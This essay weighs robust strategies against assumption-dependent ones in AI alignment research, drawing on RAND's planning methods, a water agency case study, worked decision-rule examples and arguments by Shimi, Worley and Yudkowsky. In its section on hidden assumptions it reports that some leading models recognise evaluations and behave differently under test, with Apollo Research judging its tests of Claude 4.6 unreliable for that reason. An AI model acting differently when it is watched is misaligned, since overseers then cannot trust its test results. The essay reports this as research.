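# Robust and assumption-dependent strategies in AI safety research

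## The choice between assumption-dependent plans and foundational research

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, with goals and values that people would accept. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials, defines alignment similarly and notes that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. AI safety is the wider field, covering every effort to prevent harm from AI systems, including regulation and companies' internal rules. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) places alignment at the core of AI safety but does not equate the two.

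Alignment researchers have to choose projects before the AI systems that worry them most exist, and they disagree about how those systems will come about. Some of their plans are assumption-dependent, meaning that they achieve their aims only if one or more disputed claims about the world are true. For example, a plan might depend on AI improving gradually enough for people to correct their mistakes along the way, or on researchers being able to trust AI systems to help with alignment. A load-bearing assumption is one that, if false, would make the plan fail or force a major change to it.

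Other researchers work on basic concepts and theory that they intend to be useful under many different assumptions about how AI develops. Much of this foundational work is called agent foundations, the study of what it is for a mind to pursue goals. *Agent foundations*, an introductory page on the Alignment Forum, lists open questions, including how a mind can reason about a world too large for it to consider in full, and how it can reason without knowing everything that follows from its own beliefs. Some researchers think alignment requires answers to these questions. Others prefer "prosaic" approaches, which start from the kinds of systems that companies already build.

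Choosing between assumption-dependent plans and foundational research would be much easier with agreed probabilities, but the field has none. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model of the world or the full list of outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page from RAND, the American policy research institute that developed several methods for such cases, also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes.

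### Three uses of the word "robust"

A robust strategy does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. This is usually what people mean when they call foundational work the robust choice.

Machine learning researchers also use "robust" to describe a trained model that stays reliable when conditions are worse than those it met in training, for instance when a user words a request strangely or an attacker tampers with the input. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that act with some independence, distinguishes robustness from safety, which means not causing harm. Robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a model can reliably pursue a harmful goal.

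A model can be robust to known attacks even if the research strategy behind it is fragile. Suppose a laboratory trains a model against thousands of known attacks, and the model resists all of them. The laboratory's strategy may still be fragile, because it succeeds only if future attacks resemble the known ones.

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, applies the word "robust" to definitions. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he imagines engineers who want a device to leak no information by radio, and who design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary still recovers the information from more complicated statistical patterns that correlation does not measure. Requiring zero mutual information would have prevented this, because it rules out every kind of statistical dependence. Wentworth wants similarly robust definitions of "goal", "optimisation"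 and related notions, so that a powerful AI system cannot satisfy a definition while defeating its purpose. Even if a definition is robust in this sense, producing it is not a robust strategy if it arrives too late to help.

### A worked example

Suppose a planner can spend a budget on either a focused plan or foundational research. In this invented example, the focused plan cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if assumption A holds and by nothing if A fails, while foundational research cuts it by 2 points either way. If A has probability p, the focused plan cuts the risk by an expected 10p points, so it is better than foundational research only if A is more than 20% likely.

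| Probability of A | Focused plan, expected points | Foundational work, expected points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 40% | 4 | 2 |
| 70% | 7 | 2 |

A planner who believes A is 70% likely chooses the focused plan without much thought, because it scores 7 points against 2 for the alternative. If the true probability is 15%, the focused plan scores only 1.5, and the choice was wrong. This planner is poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities don't match how often the predicted events happen. There is some evidence that planners' estimates are too high.

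The size of the error matters less than whether the true probability of A is above or below 20%. A planner who says 70% when the truth is 40% is badly calibrated but still chooses correctly. The possible losses are also unequal. With these numbers, wrongly choosing the focused plan loses at most 2 points of expected risk reduction, and only half a point if the true probability is 15%. Wrongly dismissing A and choosing foundational work when A is 70% likely loses 5 points. A general suspicion of optimism is therefore not enough reason to choose foundational work.

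The general version needs three quantities. Let a be the focused plan's gain if A holds, f1 the foundational work's gain if A holds, and f0 its gain if A fails. The focused plan is worth p × a, and the foundational work is worth p × f1 + (1 − p) × f0. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability, at which the two options have equal expected value:

break-even probability = f0 / (a − f1 + f0)

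With a = 10 and f1 = f0 = 2, this is 2/10, the 20% found above. The formula also covers cases where the value of foundational work depends on whether A holds. If theory is worth only 1 point when A holds, because other methods would have solved most of the problem, and 3 points when A fails, the break-even probability rises to 3/12, or 25%. If theory would achieve at least as much as the focused plan even when A holds (f1 at least as large as a), the focused plan is not better at any probability of A.

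The example treats a failed plan as harmless, but some plans would do damage if their assumption failed, for instance by speeding up the development of dangerous systems. If the focused plan adds 5 points of risk when A fails, the break-even probability rises from 20% to about 47%. A is also often several claims at once, which makes it less likely to hold. Five independent assumptions, each 70% likely, have only about a 17% chance of all being true, which is below the original 20% threshold. If the assumptions tend to be true or false together, the joint probability is higher and could come close to 70%.

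A planner can also avoid estimating p. One way is to condition on A, which means planning as if A were true, whatever its probability. In the example, the planner would compare 10 with 2 and always choose the focused plan. A more careful way is to ask how likely A would have to be for the choice to change. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) put a similar question to policymakers, asking what one would need to believe to reject one option and choose the other. People who cannot agree whether A is 40% or 80% likely may all agree that it is above 20%. Some decision rules do not require agreed probabilities at all.

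### What people disagree about

Two people can agree on p, the probability that a plan's assumption holds, and still choose differently between the plan and foundational research. They may disagree about how much the plan would achieve if the assumption holds, or about how much foundational research would achieve. Arguments over a research plan tend to sound like arguments about p, even when the disagreement is about one of these other quantities.

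How much the plan achieves depends partly on what counts as success. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that researchers who talk about "alignment" often differ over what they are trying to align and what properties it should have. In one common usage, a system is aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it, and by that definition better training of today's models is direct progress. Navaie's much stricter definition requires a highly capable system to stay acceptably compatible with human values in the worst case, including under attack and in circumstances unlike its training. The same research result could deserve a 10 under the first definition and a 1 under the second. If foundational work stays at 2 points, someone who uses the second definition will never prefer the focused plan, whatever they think of A.

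The value of foundational work is probably the hardest of the three to estimate, since the payoff comes only after a long chain of steps. Wentworth argues that the value is high because approximate definitions of what people want tend to fail once a powerful system optimises for them, so somebody has to find exact ones. He concedes that people sometimes succeed without exact definitions. The one-time pad, a method of encryption, was intuitively secure long before anyone could prove it, and alignment researchers might likewise stumble on a technique that works. But he replies that people also got encryption wrong many times, and that without the theory nobody could tell a lucky success from a failure until too late.

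Sceptics object that a theorist can work for years without any outside signal of being on the right track. The forum post *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* recalls Wentworth being asked how many changes of research framework separated his own programme, on natural abstractions, from the right framework for alignment, and answering "maybe 3". That could be a reason to start early or a reason to expect very little. The formula doesn't help decide between these readings, because it takes the value of foundational work as an input. A sceptic who puts that value at 0.2 points in both cases gets a break-even probability of 2%, while someone who puts it at 5 points gets 50%.

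### Foundational work has premises too

Foundational work is meant to be widely useful, but it can still fail, so the 2 points in the example are an average rather than a guaranteed gain. Suppose the work would cut the risk by 10 points if it produced a usable theory in time, and that this has a 20% chance of happening whether or not A holds. The expected gain is still 2 points, but the foundational work is now also an assumption-dependent plan, with a different assumption, and the choice depends on which of the two assumptions is more likely.

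Foundational research also depends on several assumptions. The theory has to be finished before the systems it concerns, developers have to be willing to use it, and it has to describe the systems that people actually build. Agent foundations is about agents, but *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* argues that future systems may not be agents, because cognition can largely exist without a will of its own and powerful AI might consist of many separate modules and services. If so, part of the theory would have little to apply to. Nobody has settled this question, and a theorist could answer that a collection of modules may still behave as an agent as a whole, and that a theory of agency is partly meant to explain when this happens.

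Older theory also had hidden assumptions. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as outside its environment, able to model that environment in every detail and with no need to reason about its own parts. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to predict, and it cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains it. Foundational researchers found this assumption by examining their own tools, which counts in favour of their work, but it also shows that a mathematical theory can rest on a doubtful assumption for decades.

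It is not even settled whether agent foundations belongs to mathematics, science or philosophy. Alex Altair (2025) began the discussion in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* continues it and mentions Dovetail, a research group that aims to understand AI agents through foundational mathematics. The classification matters for the estimate because one would judge a branch of mathematics by its proofs and a science by its predictions.

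### Why assumptions go unnoticed

All of this assumes that the planner knows what A is. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, Shimi (2022) argues that researchers often don't. He wrote the post at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The term "epistemological vigilance" comes from French philosophy of science and sociology, where it means the habit of spelling out and questioning the assumptions behind one's concepts and methods. In his opening example, a researcher asks children to sort their games into three categories chosen beforehand, then treats the results as confirmation of those categories. The children had little choice but to use the categories they were given, so no amount of data collected this way would expose the researcher's assumption.

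Shimi lists six premises that serve most of science and engineering well but may fail for alignment. The failures mostly come from what he calls strong optimisation, a system's power to work things out and change the world accordingly.

- Boundedness: the problem has limits that one can estimate. A bridge designer knows roughly what load to expect. For the power of future AI systems, Shimi sees no limit tighter than the laws of physics.
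- Direct access: researchers can experiment on the thing they are studying. In 2022 the systems in question did not exist.
- Iteration: one can fail safely and try again. Apollo engineers tested parts until the parts stopped breaking, but a serious failure with a powerful AI system might leave no second attempt.
- Relaxed ergodicity: one can estimate a system's future behaviour by averaging over what it might do now. A strong optimiser steers towards outcomes that are currently very improbable, so the average misleads.
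- Closedness: one can study the thing in isolation. Attackers have broken secure computers by measuring the power consumption of the processor, a detail that the security model left out.
- "Newtonian" behaviour: a push in one direction has a predictable effect. If doctors block some of a cancer's signalling pathways, the cancer may adapt and use the others.

Researchers who are careful about one assumption can make another without noticing. Shimi observes that many people accept that they have no direct access to the most powerful systems and conclude that alignment research should wait until such systems exist. That conclusion relies on iteration, because it assumes there will be time to study the systems and survive the early mistakes.

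The premises also fail together. If nobody can bound how much damage a system could do, nobody can say that a first failure would be survivable, so losing boundedness also undermines iteration. It is therefore risky to count safety techniques as independent layers of protection, because they may have a shared failure mode, a condition under which several techniques fail at once.

Conjecture believed that all six premises break by default. Shimi does not require his readers to agree, and he welcomes arguments that one of them holds. He objects to researchers who do "not even consider them, while they steer us unchecked". For boundedness, he gives three respectable responses: solve the problem without a limit, find a real limit and solve the problem within it, or impose a limit on the systems and solve the problem within that. The third response shows that people can sometimes work to make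 an assumption true, so p is not always a fact to estimate.

Hidden assumptions can cause both false positives and false negatives. A researcher who assumes that safe iteration is possible may accept an approach that will fail, while one who assumes it is impossible may reject an approach that would have worked. Shimi worries mostly about false positives, though he concedes that there is little merit in solving a harder problem than the one researchers actually face.

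His post relies on analogy and argument, and gives no count of how many alignment researchers make these mistakes. A small pilot study by Navaie comes a little closer to one. Of the ten alignment papers Navaie coded, nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. Ten papers and a single coder cannot support a precise rate, and a limitations section is not a list of the assumptions a paper depends on. Still, the pattern is consistent with a field whose authors write down the doubts they already have but seldom get outsiders to look for others.

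Since 2022, researchers have gained direct access to far more capable systems than Shimi had in mind, and testing them has exposed another assumption. A plan that relies on passed tests as evidence of safety depends on the model behaving in tests as it would in use, even if this assumption is unstated. According to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, some leading models have shown that they can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

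## Decision rules for deep uncertainty, with a water agency's plan as the example

Planners outside AI also have to act without agreed probabilities, and RAND developed two methods for them that don't start by identifying the most likely future. Planners using Assumption-Based Planning look for the assumptions an existing plan depends on. In Robust Decision Making, they test plans against hundreds or thousands of simulated futures.

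### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning while helping the US Army think about its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been extending current trends into a likely future world. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) accept in *Assumption-Based Planning* that this was reasonable in a stable period such as the Cold War, but argue that no single future is very likely in uncertain times. Their method starts from the plan instead and has five steps.

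1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning the load-bearing ones.
2. Identify the vulnerable ones. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false before the end of the planning period.
3. Define signposts: events or thresholds that clearly show a change in how vulnerable an assumption is.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if its failure would be welcome.
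5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the assumption's failure.

Dewar (2002) uses the term "load-bearing" in *Assumption-based planning*, a later book on the method. Dewar illustrates signposts with a dinner planned assuming warm weather. If the morning forecast is for evening rain, the host can postpone the dinner or move it indoors.

In the Army study, the researchers read the documents behind a draft concept for future warfare and interviewed the people who had written them. The two groups agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. One assumption was that the Army would fight alongside allied forces. The Army had spent a great deal preparing for this, but it would operate in much the same way without them, so the assumption was not important in the method's sense. Another assumption, this one implicit, was that American long-range weapons would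 be effective. If they were not, the whole concept could fail.

An alignment researcher could use the same steps. Suppose the earlier focused plan assumes that AI will improve gradually. A signpost might be a sudden jump in what new models can do, a shaping action might be an agreement among companies to limit the pace, and a hedging action might be funding some foundational work now. To find good hedges, Dewar and colleagues ask planners to imagine that the assumption has already failed and to plan seriously for that world. For this exercise, the planners condition on the assumption being false, treating a plausible failure as certain, but they keep the original plan.

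The method depends on people noticing what they take for granted. Dewar and colleagues say that planners cannot know when they have found every important assumption, and they recommend repeating the process to extend the list. They also concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works. Their main evidence is that Army planners found this one useful, which is fairly weak evidence that the resulting plans were better.

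### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making, which uses a computer, was inspired partly by Assumption-Based Planning. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, explain the idea with a set of predictions from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 commentators what life would be like in the 1990s. One expected businesses to communicate by electric transmission, while another expected a three-hour working day. Nobody in 1893 could have known which to believe. But a varied enough collection of guesses may contain something close to what happens, so a plan that does well against all of them is more likely to succeed than a plan built on one.

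The analysts first list the available actions, the uncertain factors outside the planners' control, and the measures by which different people would judge the result. They then build a model of how these relate and run it for many combinations of strategy and future. They pick a strategy that looks promising and use a computer to search for futures in which it does badly. If they find some, they change the strategy and search again. They stop when the planners are prepared to risk the remaining failures. The planners should then be able to say which futures they have chosen to neglect.

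To compare strategies, Lempert and colleagues use regret, an idea they take from the statistician L. J. Savage:

regret of a strategy in a future = best result any available strategy gets in that future − result of this strategy

A robust strategy has small regret across a wide range of futures, whichever measure of success one applies. Regret is the gap between a strategy's result in a given future and the best result possible there, so it measures the shortfall due to the choice rather than how favorable the future was. A strategy that achieves the best possible result has zero regret, even if that result is poor.

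Lempert and colleagues tried the method on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century, using four different measures of success. No fixed strategy was robust. Their final strategy sets ten-year environmental targets and adjusts policy every year to meet them, unless the cost becomes too high. They then asked RAND colleagues to invent surprises, added these to the model, and tested the strategy again. They presented the study as a demonstration and did not offer the result as a policy recommendation.

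### The Inland Empire Utilities Agency

RAND's work with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, is a more concrete case. In 2005 the agency got slightly more than half its water from a local groundwater basin, about a third from imports, and about 1% from recycling. It planned to use 75% more groundwater and recycle more than six times as much water by 2025. The agency was confident the plan would work if the climate stayed as it had been, but it had not considered climate change.

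RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes the test. Scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research combined 21 climate models and projected that winter precipitation in the region might rise by about 10% but was more likely to fall, by as much as 20%. They turned these ranges into hundreds of possible monthly weather sequences. The RAND team fed the sequences into a simulation of the agency's water supply and varied other assumptions, including the price of imported water, the pace of the recycling programme and how fast rain seeps into the ground.

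The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter. The team therefore concentrated on 200 futures in which precipitation declined, and added up the cost of supplying water and covering shortages over 35 years. It counted a plan as failing in a future if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, 20% more than the agency would expect to pay if all its planning assumptions were right. The existing plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200.

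A statistical search then identified what the failures had in common. High costs were likely only when three things happened together: precipitation fell a lot, climate change cut imports severely, and less water seeped naturally into the groundwater basin. So the plan could probably cope with a drier climate if imports held up. This finding is much more useful to a planner than a warning that the future is uncertain, because the planner knows which combination to watch for.

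The team compared the existing plan with eight alternatives. Four added extra measures immediately and then changed nothing until 2040. The other four could also add measures later. Under these, the agency would track its supply reserve and, if the five-year average fell below a threshold, improve efficiency and capture more storm water. Adding only this rule to the existing plan reduced the failures from about 120 to 30. Doing everything immediately removed almost all of them, and the agency expected local measures to be cheaper than imports. But RAND noted that managers might balk at the staff time and political effort this would take.

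The agency used the results to explain to its partners why more aggressive measures made sense. RAND's brief does not report that the agency adopted any of the eight alternatives. Other water agencies have used Robust Decision Making. According to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, a study completed in early 2020 used it to test that district's 2015 plan.

### Four rules, four answers

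In the invented example of the focused plan and foundational research, suppose the planner can now divide the budget, spending a share x on the focused plan and the rest on foundational work, and that returns are linear, so half the money buys half the gain. (Diminishing returns would be an extra reason to mix.) The gain is then 2 + 8x points if assumption A holds and 2 − 2x if it fails.

If A has probability p, the expected gain is 2 + (10p − 2)x. Above the break-even point of p = 20%, the expected gain rises with x, so a planner who maximizes expected value puts everything into the focused plan. Below it, the planner puts everything into foundational work.

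**Maximin** chooses the option whose worst result is best. For the water agency, the worst result is 2 − 2x, which is highest when x is 0. Some alignment theorists reason similarly when they look for the worst case in which a method could fail.

Savage's **minimax regret** rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. If A holds, the best possible gain is 10, so the regret is 8 − 8x. If A fails, the best possible gain is 2, so the regret is 2x. Raising x lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at x = 0.8. The regret is then 1.6 points whether or not A holds.

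**Satisficing**, the economist Herbert Simon's term, means accepting any option that meets a set standard. If the standard is a gain of at least 1 point whether or not A holds, then 2 − 2x must be at least 1, so x can be anything up to 0.5.

| Rule | Share on the focused plan | Gain if A holds | Gain if A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, p above 20% | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Expected value, p below 20% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
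| Maximin | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimax regret | 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| At least 1 point either way | 0 to 0.5 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 1 |

The answers differ because each rule uses different information. Maximin uses only the result when A fails, since a mixed budget does worse in that case, and it would give the same answer if the focused plan could gain 1,000 points instead of 10. Minimax regret assigns a high share to the focused plan because missing an opportunity loses up to 8 points, while backing a failed plan loses at most 2. Satisficing depends on the planner's standard. If the planner requires 2 points instead of 1, only x = 0 passes.

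Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses p, which can lead to odd results. If everybody agreed that A was 99% likely, a planner using maximin would still put nothing into the focused plan, for an expected gain of 2 points when 9.9 were available. A planner using minimax regret would put 80% of the money into that plan even if everybody agreed that A was only 1% likely, for an expected gain of about 0.5 when 2 were available. Nobody proposes using the rules in these cases, since the uncertainty isn't deep, but they show that a planner should check what the parties do agree on before ignoring the probabilities.

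The balance point also depends on how one measures regret. Lempert and colleagues mention a relative version, which divides the regret by the best result available in that future, because losing $100 matters more to someone who could have made $200 than to someone who could have made $1 million. In the example, relative regret is 0.8 − 0.8x if A holds and x if A fails, so the balance point drops from 0.8 to about 0.44. We can't tell from the example which version is right.

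Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice between the others even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose the planner must pick a single project. The focused plan's largest regret is 2 and foundational work's is 8, so the planner picks the focused plan. Now suppose there is a third project that gains 12 points if A fails and does 5 points of harm if A holds. The focused plan's largest regret rises to 12, because the planner could have gained 12 with the third project if A failed. Foundational work's rises only to 10, and the third project's is 15. The planner now picks foundational work, although the payoffs of the first two projects haven't changed.

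Lempert and colleagues list other problems with the rule, including that people in a group can manipulate the outcome by lying about how seriously they take a given future. They also report that Savage recommended the rule only when at least some strategies have a largest loss that everyone would consider acceptably small. This condition probably does not hold when the loss is a higher chance of catastrophe.

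If a failed plan does harm, the rules that mix plans put less into the focused one. In the earlier variation, where the focused plan adds 5 points of risk when A fails, minimax regret gives x = 0.53 instead of 0.8, and requiring at least 1 point in both cases limits x to at most 0.14. For a research plan that might speed up dangerous AI, the estimate of that harm can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule.

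### Settling for good enough

Robust Decision Making is closest to satisficing, since it looks for strategies that do well enough in many futures. In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine whether this is a rational rule. They take the RAND method seriously as an answer to deep uncertainty, and look for support for robust satisficing in decision theory and voting theory. One can think of each future as a voter who approves of every strategy that does acceptably in it. A strategy with wide approval is then a reasonable compromise even if it is no voter's favourite, and one can count the approvals without knowing how likely each future is.

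They also suggest that robust satisficing may be appealing because people still rely on probabilities without noticing, and they question why a planner should settle for a good enough strategy instead of looking for the most robust one available.

The water agency's plan failed in nearly 120 of 200 futures, but this doesn't mean it had a 60% chance of failure, because the team had left out every future in which precipitation held steady or rose. Defenders of expected value can object that if the count doesn't measure likelihood, it is hard to see why reducing it from 120 to 30 should reassure anyone. A planner who finds the reduction reassuring seems to be assuming that the 90 futures in which the plan no longer fails are, taken together, reasonably likely.

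Suppose the parties disagree about whether A is 40% or 80% likely. They all expect more from x = 1 than from x = 0.5, so a satisficer who settles for x = 0.5 picks an option they all consider worse. Robust rules have a much better case when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. If some people think A is 10% likely and others say 60%, an even split has an expected gain of 1.5 by the first estimate and 4 by the second. Neither group considers the split the best choice, but both can probably accept it.

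Lempert and colleagues would bring in probabilities late, once the analysis has reduced the uncertainties to a few that matter, and then look for the break-even point. By that stage, their approach looks rather similar to a careful expected-value calculation. The two differ more at the start, when the RAND analyst searches for futures in which the plan fails, while a planner who starts with a best estimate may never look for them.

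### Choosing assumptions to avoid false positives

Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, proposes a rule specifically for alignment research. All else equal, researchers should prefer false negatives (rejecting a scheme that would have worked) to false positives (accepting a scheme that will fail). Worley expects the outcome of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like those of a human or greater, to be either very good or catastrophic, with little in between. A false negative makes people wait longer for the benefits, but after a false positive they may lose everything.

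Worley applies this to assumptions that evidence can't settle. Any argument for a belief relies on other beliefs, which need arguments of their own, so a researcher eventually has to assume something. Worley advises choosing the assumption least likely to produce a false positive if it's wrong.

Worley's main example is whether moral facts exist. People's values conflict, so an AGI meant to serve people needs a way to resolve the conflicts. Its designers could assume that there are moral facts to guide it (realism), that there are none (anti-realism), or that the question is open (scepticism). Worley imagines a world with two people. Alice prefers cake to pie and wants to be the only one who eats cake. Bob prefers pie to cake and wants to be the only one who eats pie. The obvious solution is to give each of them their favourite.

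Suppose the AGI wrongly believes that the Golden Rule is a moral fact. It may reason that because Alice wants other people not to eat cake, she should not eat it either, and that the same goes for Bob and pie, which leaves both of them worse off. Suppose instead that the Golden Rule is a moral fact, but the AGI assumes there are no moral facts. It might notice that Alice and Bob both value fairness and adopt that as its standard. This standard will sometimes depart from the Golden Rule, but Worley expects the damage to be smaller, since moral facts would presumably influence what people value. A sceptical AGI could also start with fairness and change its mind if it learned more. Worley concludes that scepticism carries the lowest risk of a false positive.

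Like the water plan with updates, the sceptical AGI has the advantage of being able to change course. But Worley's comparison is a little unfair to realism, because the realist AGI in it holds a specific false belief and acts on it. A realist designer could instead build an AGI that believed in moral facts but remained very unsure what they were.

The paper's other example shows how much depends on the condition "all else equal". Designers can try to align an AGI through its algorithms and behaviour, which should be possible whether or not it has a mind. They could also try to work on its understanding and values as a conscious being, which fails if it has no mind. Avoiding false positives favours assuming that the AGI has no mind, but Worley recommends assuming that it is conscious. He thinks methods based on algorithms and behaviour will almost certainly fail anyway, because a system that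 optimises a measure of human values tends to drift away from the values themselves. So he accepts a higher risk of a false positive in return for some chance of success. He more or less has to accept some risk, since a researcher who cared only about avoiding false positives could do so by rejecting every scheme.

### When rejecting a working approach is also catastrophic

Worley assumes that a false negative mainly causes delay. This is reasonable if everyone waits for a better scheme. But if other developers build unsafe AI in the meantime, rejecting a scheme that would have worked can end as badly as accepting one that fails.

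Suppose a developer has a scheme that would work with probability q, and that using it leads to catastrophe if it fails. If the developer rejects it and keeps looking, there is a probability r that someone else causes a catastrophe first. Accepting the scheme carries a risk of 1 − q, so it is safer than rejecting it when q is greater than 1 − r. If r is close to zero, as in Worley's picture, the scheme has to be almost certain to work. If r is 50%, it only has to be more likely to work than to fail. If r is 90%, a scheme with an 11% chance of working is safer than waiting.

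The objection is strong, but this calculation overstates it. It assumes that a successful scheme protects everyone, although one developer's safe system may not stop another developer's unsafe one. If there is still a 30% chance that others cause a catastrophe after the scheme works, and r is 50%, the scheme would need about a 71% chance of working. Another danger is that each developer estimates r by looking at the others, concludes that they will not wait, and decides not to wait either, which gives the others a reason to do the same.

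Worley's abstract describes false positives as "pursuing research programs that will unexpectedly fail", but a failed research programme wastes mostly time and money if someone discovers the failure before deployment. The catastrophic mistake is to rely on the failed approach when deploying a powerful system. A field could therefore investigate many approaches but set strict standards for relying on any of them. The objection about other developers applies mainly to how strict those standards can be.

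### Why the water agency had it easier

People had reason to trust the RAND team's simulation, because water is conserved and the agency could measure how much it pumped and what it paid. Nobody has a comparable model of how a research budget changes the risk of catastrophe. The 10 and 2 points in the example are invented, so we would learn nothing about AI by running a thousand variations of them on a computer.

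Lempert and colleagues would answer that the model only has to generate plausible futures, not predict the right one, and that analysts can vary its structure as well as its numbers. But they also say that the set of futures has to be limited by what is known, because a set containing every conceivable future would support no conclusions. Physics and economics provide many such limits for water, whereas in AI people often disagree about the claims that would provide them, such as that progress will be gradual.

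The agency also had time to wait and see, because its reserves would decline over years and it could buy more imported water in the meantime, at a higher price. A safety plan that relies on later corrections needs failures that people can survive and a warning that is trustworthy and comes early enough. Dewar and colleagues say the basic challenge in defining signposts is to make sure they are unambiguous and not the result of a deliberate attempt to mislead. They were writing for an army, which enemies might try to deceive, but the same worry applies to AI models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

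Lempert and colleagues consider the greatest danger to their method to be a set of futures that is too narrow, and they advise analysts to include doubtful futures and remove them later if necessary. This reduces the risk of missing futures that nobody has thought of but can't eliminate it, because a computer can search only the futures its model can produce.

Even dividing known futures more finely can change the answer. Suppose again that the 2 points for foundational work are an average, from a 20% chance of a theory worth 10 points. If the planner lists the theory's arrival as a separate uncertainty, there are four futures instead of two. In the worst of them, A fails and no theory arrives. Every division of the budget then gains zero, so maximin ranks them all equally and none can guarantee 1 point any more. Minimax regret moves from x = 0.8 to x = 0.5. Only the expected-value threshold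 stays the same, at 20%. That counts in its favour, but it depends on someone having supplied the 20% chance that the theory arrives.

Adding a new kind of bad outcome can be even more disruptive. Some people are especially concerned about s-risks, which are futures with suffering on an enormous scale. They worry that an AI system built to pursue human values could, if something went slightly wrong, be worse than one with unrelated goals. For example, a programming error might reverse the sign of its objective, so that it pursued what people most want to avoid. Research that brings AI closer to human values might then reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of something worse. Given such trade-offs, some of these people can no longer say whether most AI safety projects do more good than harm, because different reasonable probabilities give different answers. They look for a mixture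 of projects whose risks offset each other.

Others think this gives up too easily. They argue that some safety research, such as working out in advance what would happen if a sign error occurred, helps under some plausible beliefs and does no harm under any, so people can publish it without agreeing on a decision rule or a probability. For projects that could plausibly backfire, they would compare the specific benefit with the specific danger, and would not let a vague sense that anything might happen cancel out a clear advantage. The pessimists respond that the dangers they have in mind are specific, and that publishing even a useful result can draw attention and effort away from other problems. Both sides accept that some research is safe to publish and some is not, but they disagree about how much of the field's current work is safe.

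## Acting as if an unlikely assumption holds: the 2022 debate

Some researchers rely on an assumption they consider unlikely. They reason that if the assumption is false, humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, so they may as well plan as if it were true. For example, a researcher might think there is only a 10% chance that AI will improve gradually, but see no way to survive a sudden jump. The researcher then plans for gradual progress and stops thinking about the jump.

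In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that acting as if an unlikely assumption holds is a bad habit. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on alignment. The debate that followed is easier to judge after working through the logic of the argument.

### When the argument is valid

Suppose a planner is choosing between two actions. Let D1 be the first action's chance of survival minus the second's if assumption A holds, and let D0 be the same difference if A fails. If A has probability p, the first action is better overall when

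p × D1 + (1 − p) × D0 > 0

If D0 is zero, then for any p above zero the answer depends only on whether D1 is positive. So the planner can ignore the worlds where A fails as long as every available action does equally well in them. This is true if we are certainly doomed without A, because every action then leaves the chance of survival at zero. It would also be true if we had a 40% chance of survival without A and nobody could change it.

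Even if survival is very unlikely without A, acting as if A holds can be the worse choice. If A is 3% likely, the focused plan from the earlier example, which gains 10 points if A holds, has an expected gain of only 0.3 points, so any alternative that reliably gains more is better. The less likely A is, the less an alternative has to gain to be better, and people mostly argue for acting as if an assumption holds when that assumption is unlikely.

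The argument also fails if the action does harm when A is false. With the 5 points of added risk used earlier and a 10% chance of A, the focused plan gains 1 point and loses 4.5 in expectation, which is worse than doing nothing. A planner who has stopped thinking about the worlds where A is false will not count that loss. The loss matters even if those worlds seem doomed, because a plan can only lower their chance of survival if that chance was above zero. Doomed worlds can also differ in ways people care about. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat transcript from September 2021, Yudkowsky says it is still better for the world to end a year later than immediately.

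Assumptions can also pile up. If the focused plan needs one assumption that is 30% likely, it is worth 3 points and still beats the 2 points from foundational research. If it needs two independent assumptions, each 30% likely, both hold only 9% of the time and the plan is worth 0.9 points. With three, they all hold 2.7% of the time and the plan is worth 0.27 points. Adding the second assumption makes the focused plan worse than foundational research, but it won't feel any different from adding the first, because by then the planner is comparing actions only in the worlds where the first one holds.

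The algebra holds for any number of assumptions. A planner could correctly consider only the last 2.7% of possibilities if nothing anyone did mattered in the other 97.3%. But that is a much bolder claim than saying nothing anyone did mattered in 70% of them.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In a post on 1 April, Yudkowsky announced a new "Death With Dignity" strategy on MIRI's behalf. He thought humanity had almost no chance of survival and suggested that people aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. A colleague at MIRI later explained that only the title and a closing answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's odds of survival, so he was still asking people to try to improve them.

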